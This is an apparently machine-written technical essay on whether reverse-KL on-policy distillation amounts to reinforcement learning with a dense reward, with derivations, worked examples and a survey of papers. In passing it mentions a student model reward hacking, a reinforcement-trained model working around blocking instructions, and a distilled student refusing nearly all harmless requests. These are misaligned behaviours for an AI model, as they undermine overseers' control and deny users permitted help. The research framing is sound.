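# Is reverse-KL on-policy distillation reinforcement learning with a dense reward?

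## What on-policy distillation is, and four meanings of "reward-free"

On-policy distillation trains one language model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student generates a piece of text. The teacher, which stays fixed, assigns a probability to each token, and the training update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Developers use the method to transfer a large model's skills to a small one and, more recently, to merge several specialist models into a single general one.

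Researchers disagree about what kind of method on-policy distillation is. Developers commonly measure the gap between student and teacher with the reverse KL divergence. Minimizing it gives an update of the same form as in reinforcement learning, with the teacher's probabilities supplying the reward. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) accordingly treats distillation as policy optimization with a teacher-derived reward. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) places much the same step in the tradition of imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert and may never see a reward. The label matters in practice when an experimenter wants to use on-policy distillation as the reward-free side of a comparison with reinforcement learning.

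### Tokens, divergences and policy gradients

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its input is the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. A sampler draws one token and appends it to the prefix, and the model runs again. A rollout is a complete text that the model samples during training. Suppose the prompt is "What is 15% of 80?" and the student's rollout is "10% is 8 and 5% is 5, so 13." The right answer is 12. The student's mistake comes after the prefix "10% is 8 and 5% is", where (say) the student gives probability 0.6 to "5" and 0.4 to "4", while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.99.

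The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities lie. It is an average of log-probability differences, and it comes in two directions because one can average over the student's tokens or over the teacher's. Write π for the student, q for the teacher and s for the prefix:

$$\text{reverse KL} = \sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(v \mid s)}{q(v \mid s)}, \qquad \text{forward KL} = \sum_v q(v \mid s)\,\log\frac{q(v \mid s)}{\pi(v \mid s)}$$

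At the slip in the example, reverse KL is 2.09 and forward KL is 0.86, using natural logarithms. Both are zero only when the student and teacher give every token the same probability. Reverse KL is larger here because the student often draws a token that the teacher gives almost no probability.

Forward KL grows large in the opposite situation, when the student gives almost no probability to a token that the teacher uses often. If the teacher splits its probability evenly between two phrasings and the student puts 0.99 on one of them, forward KL is 1.61 and reverse KL is only 0.64. As the student's 0.99 approaches 1, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL stays below 0.70. This is why people call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mode-covering. A student too small to copy everything tends to concentrate its probability on some of the teacher's favoured outputs under reverse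 KL, and to spread it over all of them under forward KL.

In reinforcement learning terms, the prefix is a state, the next token is an action, and the model is a policy that picks actions. Reinforcement learning for language models commonly scores the result of a whole rollout, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A policy gradient then raises the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to the score. Implementations usually subtract an average score first, so that a worse-than-average rollout becomes less likely. Our rollout ending in "13" scores 0, and if other attempts reached 12, every token in it gets the same downward push, including those in the correct step "10% is 8".

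A teacher can give a finer score by grading each token with the log-ratio, which is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. The log-ratio is −4.09 for the mistaken "5" and would have been +0.91 for "4", had the student drawn it. It is close to zero for the final "13", because 8 and 5 do make 13 and a good teacher will predict that token with near certainty once the mistake is in the prefix. Thinking Machines' October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* shows this with a real rollout, in which a small student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong line of thought and hardly penalized the wrong final answer.

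### Who writes the text, and how dense the feedback is

Thinking Machines sorts the main training methods by two properties, and the rest of the argument depends on keeping the two apart.

| Method | Who writes the training text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A person or another model | On every token |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | The student | One score per rollout |
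| On-policy distillation | The student | On every token |

In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to predict each token of a text from another source. It gets feedback on every token, but at prefixes it might never reach by itself. Helwig's *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)*, in the documentation for the training library verl, gives the example of a student that prefers algebraic proofs and a teacher that prefers geometric ones. Training on the teacher's texts mostly improves the student's geometry, and the student may keep writing algebraic proofs without ever having been corrected on them. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by training the student on text it generates itself. But each rollout gets only one score, however long it is, and that score doesn't show which token was at fault. In on-policy distillation, the teacher gives feedback on each token of the student's own algebraic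 proofs. Training can also start before a rollout is finished, because the teacher can score a token without the final answer.

"On-policy" specifies only the source of the prefixes. The measure of disagreement is a separate choice in the general objective that Song and Zheng (2026) write in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. A developer can apply forward KL to the student's own text, or reverse KL to text from another source.

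### From DAgger to the pipelines of 2026

The idea is older than language models. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied learners that copy an expert's actions, such as steering in a racing game. A learner that errs with probability ε at the states an expert visits can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake can lead it into states absent from its training data, where it may keep making them. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes grew linearly with T.

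Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), runs the current learner, asks the expert what it would have done at each state the learner reached, adds those labels to the data and trains again. The guarantee then becomes roughly linear in T, but it is multiplied by a factor for how much harm one wrong step does if the expert takes over afterwards. If even the expert cannot recover from the learner's mistakes, that factor can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. DAgger needs the expert's choices but does not need to observe the true costs of the task. People who regard on-policy distillation as reward-free are relying, knowingly or not, on its descent from DAgger.

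Two papers of June 2023 applied the idea to language models and described it in rather different terms. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, presented it as imitation learning in which the learner can query the expert. Their method, generalized knowledge distillation, treats the text the student has written as fixed data. The update differentiates the divergence at each prefix and ignores how the student's parameters affected which prefixes came up. The method allows different divergences and different shares of student-written text. With students of 77 million to 800 million parameters and a teacher of about 3 billion, they found gains over the starting student roughly twice those of older distillation methods on summarization, translation and arithmetic (2.1, 1.7 and 1.9 times).

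Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, started from the reverse KL between whole texts and derived its gradient with the policy gradient theorem, so a token's score includes the log-ratios of the tokens after it. They likened their pipeline to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chat models on people's preferences. They also ran into reward hacking, a problem usually associated with reinforcement learning. So people have disagreed about what to call the method since it was first used on language models.

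For a while, on-policy distillation was a technique for small models. Interest rose because *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's family of open models, compared it with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, which scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from a larger Qwen3 model raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. Distillation also scored higher on AIME'25 and on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

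Readers sometimes conclude too much from these numbers. The experiment used only mathematics and coding prompts, and the report gives the loss as "the KL divergence" without specifying a direction, so the result cannot be attributed to reverse KL in particular. The report also says that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, based on pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. On AIME'24, pass@64 rose from 90.0% to 93.3% with distillation and did not change with reinforcement learning, but the test has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to one extra problem.

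Thinking Machines set out to reproduce the result with a smaller setup. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base model to 60% on AIME'24, then brought it to 70% in about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. It estimated that further fine-tuning would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, though it extrapolated the fine-tuning figure from a trend line and took the reinforcement-learning figure from the Qwen report instead of running its own. The code is more informative about what the method is. The company says that a reinforcement-learning script that already penalizes drift from a reference model can be adapted for on-policy distillation by changing one line to replace the reference model with the teacher.

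By 2026 the method was being used to train very large models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters, with 15 billion active per token. According to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the developers trained specialist teachers separately, mostly by reinforcement learning in domains such as mathematics, coding and search. They then let one student write its own answers and scored each answer with the teacher for its domain. The student improved from 89.3% to 94.1% on AIME 2025, slightly above its best teacher's 93.9%. On the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, however, it reached 45.4% against a teacher's 51.7%, and its creative-writing score fell by nearly four points. The report calls this step "an on-policy reinforcement learning process".

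Others followed with their own variants. DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers and compared probabilities over the full vocabulary, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Solar Open 2 used twelve teachers and reverse KL. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes four teachers and *forward* KL, computed over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, with all other tokens grouped into one category. All of these are called on-policy distillation, so a claim about "the method" may hold for only some of them.

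### Why a researcher wants a control arm

Suppose a laboratory trains one copy of a model by reinforcement learning and another by supervised fine-tuning, and the first copy comes out more goal-directed. For example, it keeps working toward an end after setbacks, or finds a way around an instruction that blocks it. The two copies differ in the text they trained on as well as in the reward, since the first learned from rollouts it wrote itself and the second from text written by someone else. That difference alone can change a model. Thinking Machines found that training a model on chats it had written itself preserved its chat skills better than training it on chats from a larger model in the same family. The comparison therefore can't show whether the reward or the text made the first copy more goal-directed.

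A control arm is a training condition that lacks the factor under study and otherwise stays the same. Ordinary fine-tuning is a poor control for reinforcement learning because it changes both who writes the training text and what signal the model learns from. On-policy distillation looks much better because the student still writes its own text, and a teacher's probabilities replace the outcome score. If the distilled copy also becomes goal-directed, reward on outcomes was not necessary for the change. If only the reinforcement-learning copy does, that suggests the signal made the difference, although the two signals differ in density as well as in kind. The Qwen3 comparison has this design but measured only performance on mathematics, coding and general-knowledge benchmarks, which are weak evidence about conduct.

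The inference is valid only if the distillation arm is "reward-free", which can mean at least four things.

### Four meanings of "reward-free"

The plainest meaning is that training never checks an outcome, so no program marks the final answer and no judge grades the reply. Solar Open 2 meets this condition, since its report gives the distillation KL as the entire objective. Many pipelines do not. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes how MiMo-V2.5, a successor to MiMo-V2-Flash, adds a weighted outcome-reward term to each token's distillation score. According to Helwig's documentation, verl adds the usual task-reward loss to the distillation loss by default, so an experimenter who turns on distillation and changes no other settings gets a "reward-free" arm that includes an outcome reward.

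Under a stricter definition, training is reward-free only if the update is not a policy gradient, meaning that no score multiplies the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability. verl supports both kinds of update. It can differentiate the divergence directly, much as in fine-tuning with soft labels, or it can compute the sampled token's log-ratio, treat it as a constant, and use it as the reward in a policy-gradient update. With reverse KL, the two methods can produce the same update on average, which makes this distinction hard to rely on.

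*MOPD* (2026) compared a policy-gradient loss with a loss over several top-ranked tokens at each position. With teachers trained by reinforcement learning from the student's own starting model, the two losses scored within about two points of each other on all five benchmarks. With a stronger mathematics teacher of different origin, the policy-gradient run's performance declined and the top-ranked-token run collapsed around step 18. The form of the update can apparently affect stability a good deal, even when it has little effect on the final score.

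"Reward-free" can also mean that no token gains or loses probability because of what comes after it. Suppose a student opens a problem with a roundabout method and usually makes mistakes in the algebra that follows. The teacher gives the opening the same probability as the student does, so the opening's log-ratio is zero. The full-sequence gradient, which Gu and colleagues started from, still makes the opening less likely because of the later log-ratios. The per-token update leaves the opening alone and corrects only the algebra. Most current practice uses the per-token update. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that summing over later tokens biases the length of the student's responses and makes the updates noisy. Thinking Machines concedes that counting later tokens is more correct mathematically, but reports that doing so did not improve results. This meaning may matter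 most for a study of goal-directed behavior, because "goal-directed" roughly means choosing actions for their consequences.

Finally, "reward-free" can mean that the teacher itself was not trained with reinforcement learning. A run can check no outcomes, differentiate the divergence directly and ignore later tokens, yet still train the student to match a model produced by reinforcement learning. A student that copies such a teacher closely may pick up whatever behavior the reward instilled, including habits of pursuing goals. The 2023 experiments were reward-free in this sense. Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and Gu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on pairs of instructions and responses. The teachers for Qwen3's smaller models had been through two stages of reinforcement learning, and most of MiMo-V2-Flash's specialist teachers came directly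 from reinforcement learning. The well-known Qwen3 comparison is therefore between reward applied directly to the student and reward that reaches the student through a teacher.

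## Derivation: how minimizing reverse KL becomes a policy gradient

The case for calling on-policy distillation reinforcement learning begins with a short calculation of how the student's parameters should change to reduce the reverse KL at a single prefix. The calculation treats the prefix as fixed and ignores the next token's effect on later tokens.

### The gradient at one prefix

Write θ for the student's parameters and ∇ for the gradient with respect to them, which is the direction in which a quantity grows fastest. As before, π is the student and q the teacher. With the prefix left out of the notation, the reverse KL is

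$$D = \sum_v \pi(v)\,\bigl[\log \pi(v) - \log q(v)\bigr]$$

The teacher is fixed, so θ enters each term in two places: the weight π(v) and the logarithm log π(v). The product rule gives one sum for each:

$$\nabla D = \sum_v \nabla \pi(v)\,\bigl[\log \pi(v) - \log q(v)\bigr] \;+\; \sum_v \pi(v)\,\nabla \log \pi(v)$$

The sum on the right comes from the student's own log-probability, and it is always zero. Since ∇log π(v) equals ∇π(v) divided by π(v),

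$$\sum_v \pi(v)\,\nabla \log \pi(v) = \sum_v \nabla \pi(v) = \nabla \sum_v \pi(v) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

In words, the probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever some tokens gain, others lose.

In the sum that remains, replace ∇π(v) with π(v)∇log π(v). Then reverse the sign, because training moves downhill:

$$-\nabla D = \sum_v \pi(v)\,\bigl[\log q(v) - \log \pi(v)\bigr]\,\nabla \log \pi(v) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\bigl[\rho(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)\bigr]$$

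Here ρ(a) is the log-ratio of a token a that the student draws, and 𝔼 is the average over such draws. This is a policy gradient with the log-ratio as the score. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses the result to justify training on a sampled penalty without a reward for correctness.

The calculation's one condition, stated in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), is that the teacher must give some probability to every token the student might draw. Otherwise the reverse KL is infinite. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, the condition usually holds when both models share a vocabulary and the developer can see all the teacher's probabilities. If an interface hides the small probabilities, the developer has to choose a substitute value to compute the log-ratio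 for those tokens.

Adding the same number to the score of every token at a prefix doesn't change the average update, because that number multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability, which averages to zero. Token scores therefore matter only relative to one another, and a log-ratio of zero isn't necessarily neutral.

### Three tokens, worked through

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. A model's last layer gives each token a raw number, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In terms of a token's logit z, the gradient of the reverse KL is

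$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_v} = \pi(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)} - D\right]$$

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Teacher probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Log-ratio | −1.10 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Gradient of reverse KL on the logit | 0.360 | −0.149 | −0.211 |

The reverse KL is 0.659 + 0 − 0.161 = 0.498. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so A's logit falls while B's and C's rise.

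B rises even though the student and teacher already agree on it, because its log-ratio of zero is above the average of −0.498. In the first small step B even gains more probability than C, the token the teacher favours most, because the factor π(v) in the formula makes reverse KL slow to raise a token that the student rarely draws. (The forward KL gradient would be 0.4, 0 and −0.4 for A, B and C, which leaves B's logit unchanged.) B's probability later falls back to the teacher's value, because the gradient reaches zero only when all three log-ratios are equal, which happens only when the student matches the teacher.

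A sampled update uses only one of these tokens. If the student draws A, the logits move in the direction (−0.44, 0.33, 0.11). If it draws B, they don't move. If it draws C, they move in the direction (−0.97, −0.48, 1.45). Weighted by the student's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these updates average to (−0.360, 0.149, 0.211), which is exactly the downhill step in the table, even though none of them has the correct direction on its own.

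### A fixed reward plus an entropy bonus

The log-ratio is an unusual reward because it depends on the student's own probability, as well as on the state and action as in a textbook problem. If the student learns to draw C more often, the reward for drawing C shrinks from 1.61 toward zero. One could object that a score that changes with the student is a measure of distance, and that calling it a reward uses the word too loosely.

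The objection loses most of its force once the score is split into two parts:

$$-D = \underbrace{\sum_v \pi(v)\,\log q(v)}_{\text{average reward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Bigl(-\sum_v \pi(v)\,\log \pi(v)\Bigr)}_{\text{entropy}}$$

The reward in this version is the teacher's log probability, which is fixed for each token and doesn't depend on the student. The other part of the objective is the student's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. In the example, the expected reward is −1.396 and the entropy is 0.898, which add up to −0.498.

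Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning maximizes this kind of sum. It adds a bonus for spreading probability across actions, to keep the policy from settling on one too early, and its scores contain −log π for the same reason that the log-ratio does. Training on human preferences commonly subtracts a similar term from the reward, the gap between the policy's log-probability and that of a reference model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that putting the sampled gap into the reward gives the correct gradient on average for the penalized objective. If these methods count as reinforcement learning, a score that depends on the policy isn't enough to exclude distillation.

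The entropy bonus keeps the student from putting all its probability on the teacher's most likely token, C. If the reward were log teacher probability alone, a student that always writes C would get the highest average reward, −0.693, compared with −1.030 for a student that matches the teacher perfectly. Training would therefore push the student to always write C, even though the teacher writes something else half of the time. With the bonus, the perfect match scores 0 and the student that always writes C scores −0.693, which is worse than the untrained student's −0.498.

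The best policy also depends on the size of the entropy bonus. If the developer multiplies the entropy by a weight β, the best policy gives each token a probability proportional to q(v) raised to the power 1/β, which matches the teacher only when β = 1. With β = 0.5 the student would end up at about (0.11, 0.24, 0.66), and as β approaches zero it would end up choosing only C. Reverse-KL distillation is therefore a special case of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, with β fixed at 1 so that the best policy is to imitate the teacher. In the first update of the example, the entropy bonus accounts for 0.232 of the 0.360 drop in A's logit, and for roughly two-thirds of the change in the other two logits.

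This derivation does not connect the reward to success at a task. In *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare the distillation gradient with that of reinforcement learning on correct answers. They identify the log-ratio as an implicit reward for each token and point out that its sign is unrelated to correctness. A token in a correct solution gets a negative reward whenever the student is more confident in it than the teacher, and a token in a wrong solution can get a positive one. They therefore check the final answer and zero out every token reward whose sign disagrees with the result. They report that this beat standard distillation on six reasoning benchmarks, but the method adds an outcome reward. The log-ratio alone rewards agreement with the teacher, and whether that agreement is useful depends on the teacher (or, in some interpretations,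 on how the teacher differs from a reference model).

### The Thinking Machines implementation

The code that Thinking Machines published in 2025 applies the identity quite literally. It reuses the reinforcement-learning script for Tinker, the company's training interface, and has four steps:

1. The program connects to the teacher through a client that returns only probabilities and text. No gradient can reach the teacher.
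2. The student writes rollouts as it would in reinforcement learning, and the program records the log-probability of each token when the student draws it.
3. The teacher reads those rollouts and returns its own log-probability for every token in them. The program subtracts the teacher's number from the student's and calls the difference the reverse KL.
4. The program flips the sign, stores the result as each token's advantage, and calls the script's ordinary reinforcement-learning loss.

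In a policy gradient, an action's advantage normally means how much better it is than the average action in the same state. Here the term is used loosely for the log-ratio, with no average subtracted. The name "reverse KL" in step 3 is also loose, because the divergence is an average and the program has only one sample from it. In the three-token example the program would record 1.10, 0 or −1.61, although a true KL is never negative. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) identifies this quantity as the standard "k1" estimator, which is correct on average even though individual samples can be negative.

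The loss in step 4 multiplies each advantage by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current student divided by its probability when the student drew it. The ratio only partly corrects for any changes in the student since it wrote the text, because the advantage still contains the student's old log-probability. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the log-ratio with the current student and proves that the average gradient then equals that of the exact reverse KL at the collected prefixes, even when an older student wrote them. The proof assumes an exact ratio. In training, the paper clips the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, which limits how much one token can change the student but breaks the equality. *Finding the Evidence* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar clipped loss.

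### The exact divergence and its top-k approximations

Alternatively, we can differentiate the divergence directly at each prefix. The main options differ in how much information they require from the teacher and in the benefits they provide.

| Version | Teacher probabilities needed at each prefix | Average gradient | Noise at a fixed prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL over the vocabulary | All | Exact | None |
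| Top-k, student rescaled, tail dropped | k | Approximate | None |
| Top-k plus one category for the tail | k | Approximate | None |
| Sampled log-ratio as a reward | 1 | Exact | Yes |
| Sampled squared log-ratio as a loss | 1 | Exact | Yes |

(The two "exact" entries for sampled versions assume that the current student wrote the text and that the developer doesn't clip anything.)

Computing the exact KL requires the teacher's log-probability for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, at every position of every rollout. That is a lot of data to store and move, so many developers keep only the k tokens with the highest probability under the current student. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses k = 16, rescales the student's probabilities on those tokens to sum to 1, and drops the rest.

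He et al. use a similar loss with k = 128 and show that the approximation brings back the term that vanished in the derivation. Over the whole vocabulary, that term is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so it is zero. Over the kept tokens, it is the gradient of the logarithm of their total probability, which can change. Minimizing the loss therefore also pushes probability out of the kept set, regardless of how much probability the teacher assigns to the tokens outside it.

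When a student already matches its teacher, with both assigning probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three tokens, the exact gradient is zero. Truncating the loss to the top two tokens instead gives logit gradients of 0.067, 0.033 and −0.100, so the next update makes the third token more likely and moves the student away from the teacher.

He and colleagues built a larger example in which the loss keeps two of 102 tokens. After 40 updates, the truncated loss had fallen from −0.117 to −0.502, but the true reverse KL had risen from 0.054 to 0.430, and the student's probability outside the two kept tokens had grown from 20% to 46%. The average sampled-token update, run from the same starting point, reduced the true KL to 0.0145.

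They investigated this because of a problem in training GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, as a coding agent with GLM-5.2 as its teacher. The top-k loss fell while the student degenerated into severe repetition, whereas the sampled-token version stayed stable. They offer the escaping probability only as a possible cause. The size of the push depends on how much student probability lies outside the kept set, and they chose the 20% in the constructed example to make the effect visible. In a run with a smaller student, Qwen3.5-9B, the 128 kept tokens held 99.97% of the teacher's probability on average, which suggests that the tail usually matters little in that run.

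That smaller student improved on three software-engineering benchmarks with either loss, gaining 2.6, 3.5 and 2.8 points with the top-k loss and 3.8, 2.0 and 2.2 points with sampled tokens. Raising k as far as 1,024 did not consistently help.

Other forms of truncation avoid the outward push. Lin and colleagues describe a version that rescales the teacher as well as the student, which gives a true KL between the two shortened lists. This KL is zero when the models agree, but it ignores everything outside the list. In the original three-token example with k = 2, it would give C's logit no gradient, even though C is the teacher's most likely token. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gathers all the remaining tokens into one extra category and compares the two models' total probability on it. Training can then correct that total, but not the order of the tokens within the category.

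### One sampled token, as a reward or as a loss

Sampling avoids truncation but adds noise. In the three-token example, the variance of a single sampled gradient, summed over the three logits, is 0.32, so the typical error on one draw is about 0.56, while the true gradient has a length of only 0.44. Averaging over the many thousands of tokens in a batch removes much of this noise. The exact KL has no such noise at a given prefix, although the prefixes still vary from batch to batch.

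Some sampled tokens produce much larger updates than others. In *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that the size of a sampled update on the logits (the sum of its absolute values) is 2|ρ(a)|(1 − π(a)). It is large when the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the token is far from 1 and the student's probability is low. In the example, drawing A produces an update of size 0.88, and drawing C produces one of 2.90. When they distilled an 8-billion-parameter model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one, the 5% of tokens with the largest absolute log-ratios accounted for 54% of the total update size, and the top 10% for 75%. Xiao and colleagues found that the top 20% accounted for about 80% in a different pair of models. The reward is dense in that it scores every token, but most of the scores are close to zero.

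Reinforcement learning usually reduces noise by subtracting an average score, or baseline, and *KL for a KL* (2026) does this for distillation. The average log-ratio at a prefix is minus the reverse KL, so subtracting it adds the reverse KL to every score there. This doesn't change the average update. The paper derives an approximate formula in which the variance falls most where student and teacher disagree most. The formula can't hold everywhere, because in the three-token example the baseline raises the variance from 0.32 to 0.48. This happens because C already has the largest log-ratio and the largest gradient, and the baseline raises its score further, from 1.61 to 2.11.

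Whether the software treats the score as a constant matters much more. In the Thinking Machines code, the advantage is a fixed number, and the program differentiates only the student's probability of the token. If a programmer instead put the sampled difference, log π(a) − log q(a), into the loss and differentiated it, the teacher's term would disappear because it doesn't depend on θ. The remaining term, ∇log π(a), averages to zero, so the student would receive only noise and learn nothing from the teacher. *A Comedy of Estimators* finds the same for the KL penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning, where using the sampled difference as a loss amounts to having no penalty. The general reason, according to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), is that the parameters affect both the number computed for a token and the chance of drawing that token, and differentiating the sampled number captures only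 the first effect.

A small change to the loss repairs this. Square the log-ratio and halve it, which gives what researchers call the K2 estimator:

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(a)^2, \qquad -\nabla L(a) = \rho(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)$$

The right-hand side is the sampled policy gradient again. The two gradients match for each token the student draws, so they have the same variance as well as the same average. K2 is a slightly biased estimate of the divergence itself (it averages 0.492 in the example, and the true value is 0.498), but training uses only the gradient. Shao and colleagues train their students this way and describe the method as loss-based, with no policy-gradient term. They also note that its update has the same direction as the update from the log-ratio reward used for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, before clipping.

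Two programmers could therefore start from the same student, teacher and rollouts, one writing a reinforcement-learning script and the other a squared-error loss, and end up with the same trained model. To that extent, treating the signal as a reward or a loss is an implementation choice. The equivalence holds only when the current student generated the text. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the K2 gradient becomes biased when an older version of the student generated it. He and colleagues handle this case with an importance ratio.

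The choice also affects how easily a developer can give each token credit for later log-ratios. In a reinforcement-learning script, the developer can do this by raising the discount factor, which Thinking Machines sets to zero. The squared loss scores each position separately and has no discount factor.

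## Theory: what the per-token update leaves out of reinforcement learning

Each token the student writes becomes part of the prefix for all later tokens, so changing one token's probability also changes which prefixes the student reaches. The calculation at a single prefix leaves out this effect. Reinforcement learning normally accounts for it by giving an action credit for what follows, but the per-token update gives a token no such credit.

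### The missing term

Write a_t for the token at position t, s_t for the prefix before it, ρ_t for its log-ratio and T for the length of the text. The log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the whole text, so the reverse KL between whole texts is the average of −(ρ_1 + … + ρ_T). Its downhill gradient is

$$-\nabla D_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\rho_1 + \dots + \rho_T)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

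In this form, every log-ratio in the text multiplies every token's gradient. Those of earlier tokens cancel on average, because they are already settled when the student draws a_t, and a score that doesn't depend on the token has no average effect. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, compare what remains with the per-token update:

$$\text{full-sequence gradient} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\rho_t + \rho_{t+1} + \dots + \rho_T)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

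$$\text{per-token update} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

The per-token update leaves out ρ_{t+1} + … + ρ_T, the credit a token would get for its effect on later log-ratios. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* calls including these terms ordinary causal credit assignment, since a token can influence the text after it but not the text before it. A discount factor γ gives updates between the per-token one and the full sum by multiplying the log-ratio k tokens later by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a log-ratio ten tokens later gets a weight of about a third, and one a hundred tokens later gets almost none.

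*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the usual choice of γ = 0 as an approximation to the full gradient. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also distinguishes between the two.

*GR-OPD* (2026) derives the missing term another way. It writes the divergence over whole texts as a sum over prefixes, weighting the reverse KL at each prefix by the student's probability of reaching that prefix. By the product rule, the gradient then has two parts. The per-token update keeps the local part, which comes from changing the KL at each prefix, and omits the part that comes from changing the probability of reaching it.

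For this reason *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* calls the update a semi-gradient. If texts have a fixed length and the loss sums the KL over all positions, its average over student rollouts equals the reverse KL between whole texts. But the update follows only part of that loss's gradient. A developer can therefore monitor the correct loss during training while the update moves the model toward something other than that loss's minimum.

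### A two-step example

Suppose the teacher begins a text with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After B, the student can match the teacher exactly. After A, its reverse KL is at least 1 nat (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), for example because the student always writes the same word there and the teacher gives that word a probability of 0.37.

If the student also begins with A half of the time, both first tokens have a log-ratio of zero, and the per-token update leaves them alone. The full-sequence gradient adds the later log-ratios, which average −1 after A and 0 after B, so A becomes less likely. If p is the student's probability of A, the reverse KL between whole texts is

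$$p \log\frac{p}{0.5} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.5} + p \cdot 1$$

which is smallest at p = 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. At that point A's log-ratio has risen to 0.62. Subtracting the later cost of 1 gives −0.38, which is also B's score, so the gradient is zero.

| | Per-token update | Full-sequence gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Student's final probability of A | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Reverse KL at the first token | 0 | 0.11 |
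| Average reverse KL afterwards | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Under the full-sequence objective, the student learns to diverge somewhat from the teacher on the first token to avoid prefixes after which it would diverge more. If it could also match the teacher after A, both methods would leave the probability of A at 0.5.

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove a general version. The full-sequence gradient at a prefix equals the per-token reverse-KL gradient for an altered teacher. The altered teacher's probability for each token is the real teacher's probability multiplied by e^(−K) and rescaled, where K is the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's continuations after that token. In the example, A's 0.5 becomes 0.18, B's stays at 0.5, and rescaling gives 0.27 and 0.73. Strauss and colleagues call this preference for tokens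 with a lower K a "future agreement bias".

The altered teacher changes as the student learns, because K depends on the current student. So the full-sequence gradient can push the student away from a token even when the student will eventually be able to match the teacher everywhere. If the student hasn't yet learned how to continue after A and the later KL is 5 nats, the altered teacher gives A a probability of 0.7%. A student that follows it will write A about 75 times less often than the real teacher, and will get correspondingly less practice at what comes after A. Strauss and colleagues expect such a student to learn later positions before earlier ones. They prove that the full-sequence objective can take exponentially longer than the per-token one on a simple task, finding the path from the root of a binary tree to a given leaf.

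They also show the bias in a language model. They distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B and tested the teacher and students on harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a safety-training dataset. The teacher refused 17.5% of the requests. The student trained on the full-sequence objective refused nearly all of them, while students trained on per-token objectives did not. A plausible reason is that refusals are short and formulaic, so student and teacher agree on almost every word once a refusal has begun, whereas a real answer gives them many more chances to disagree.

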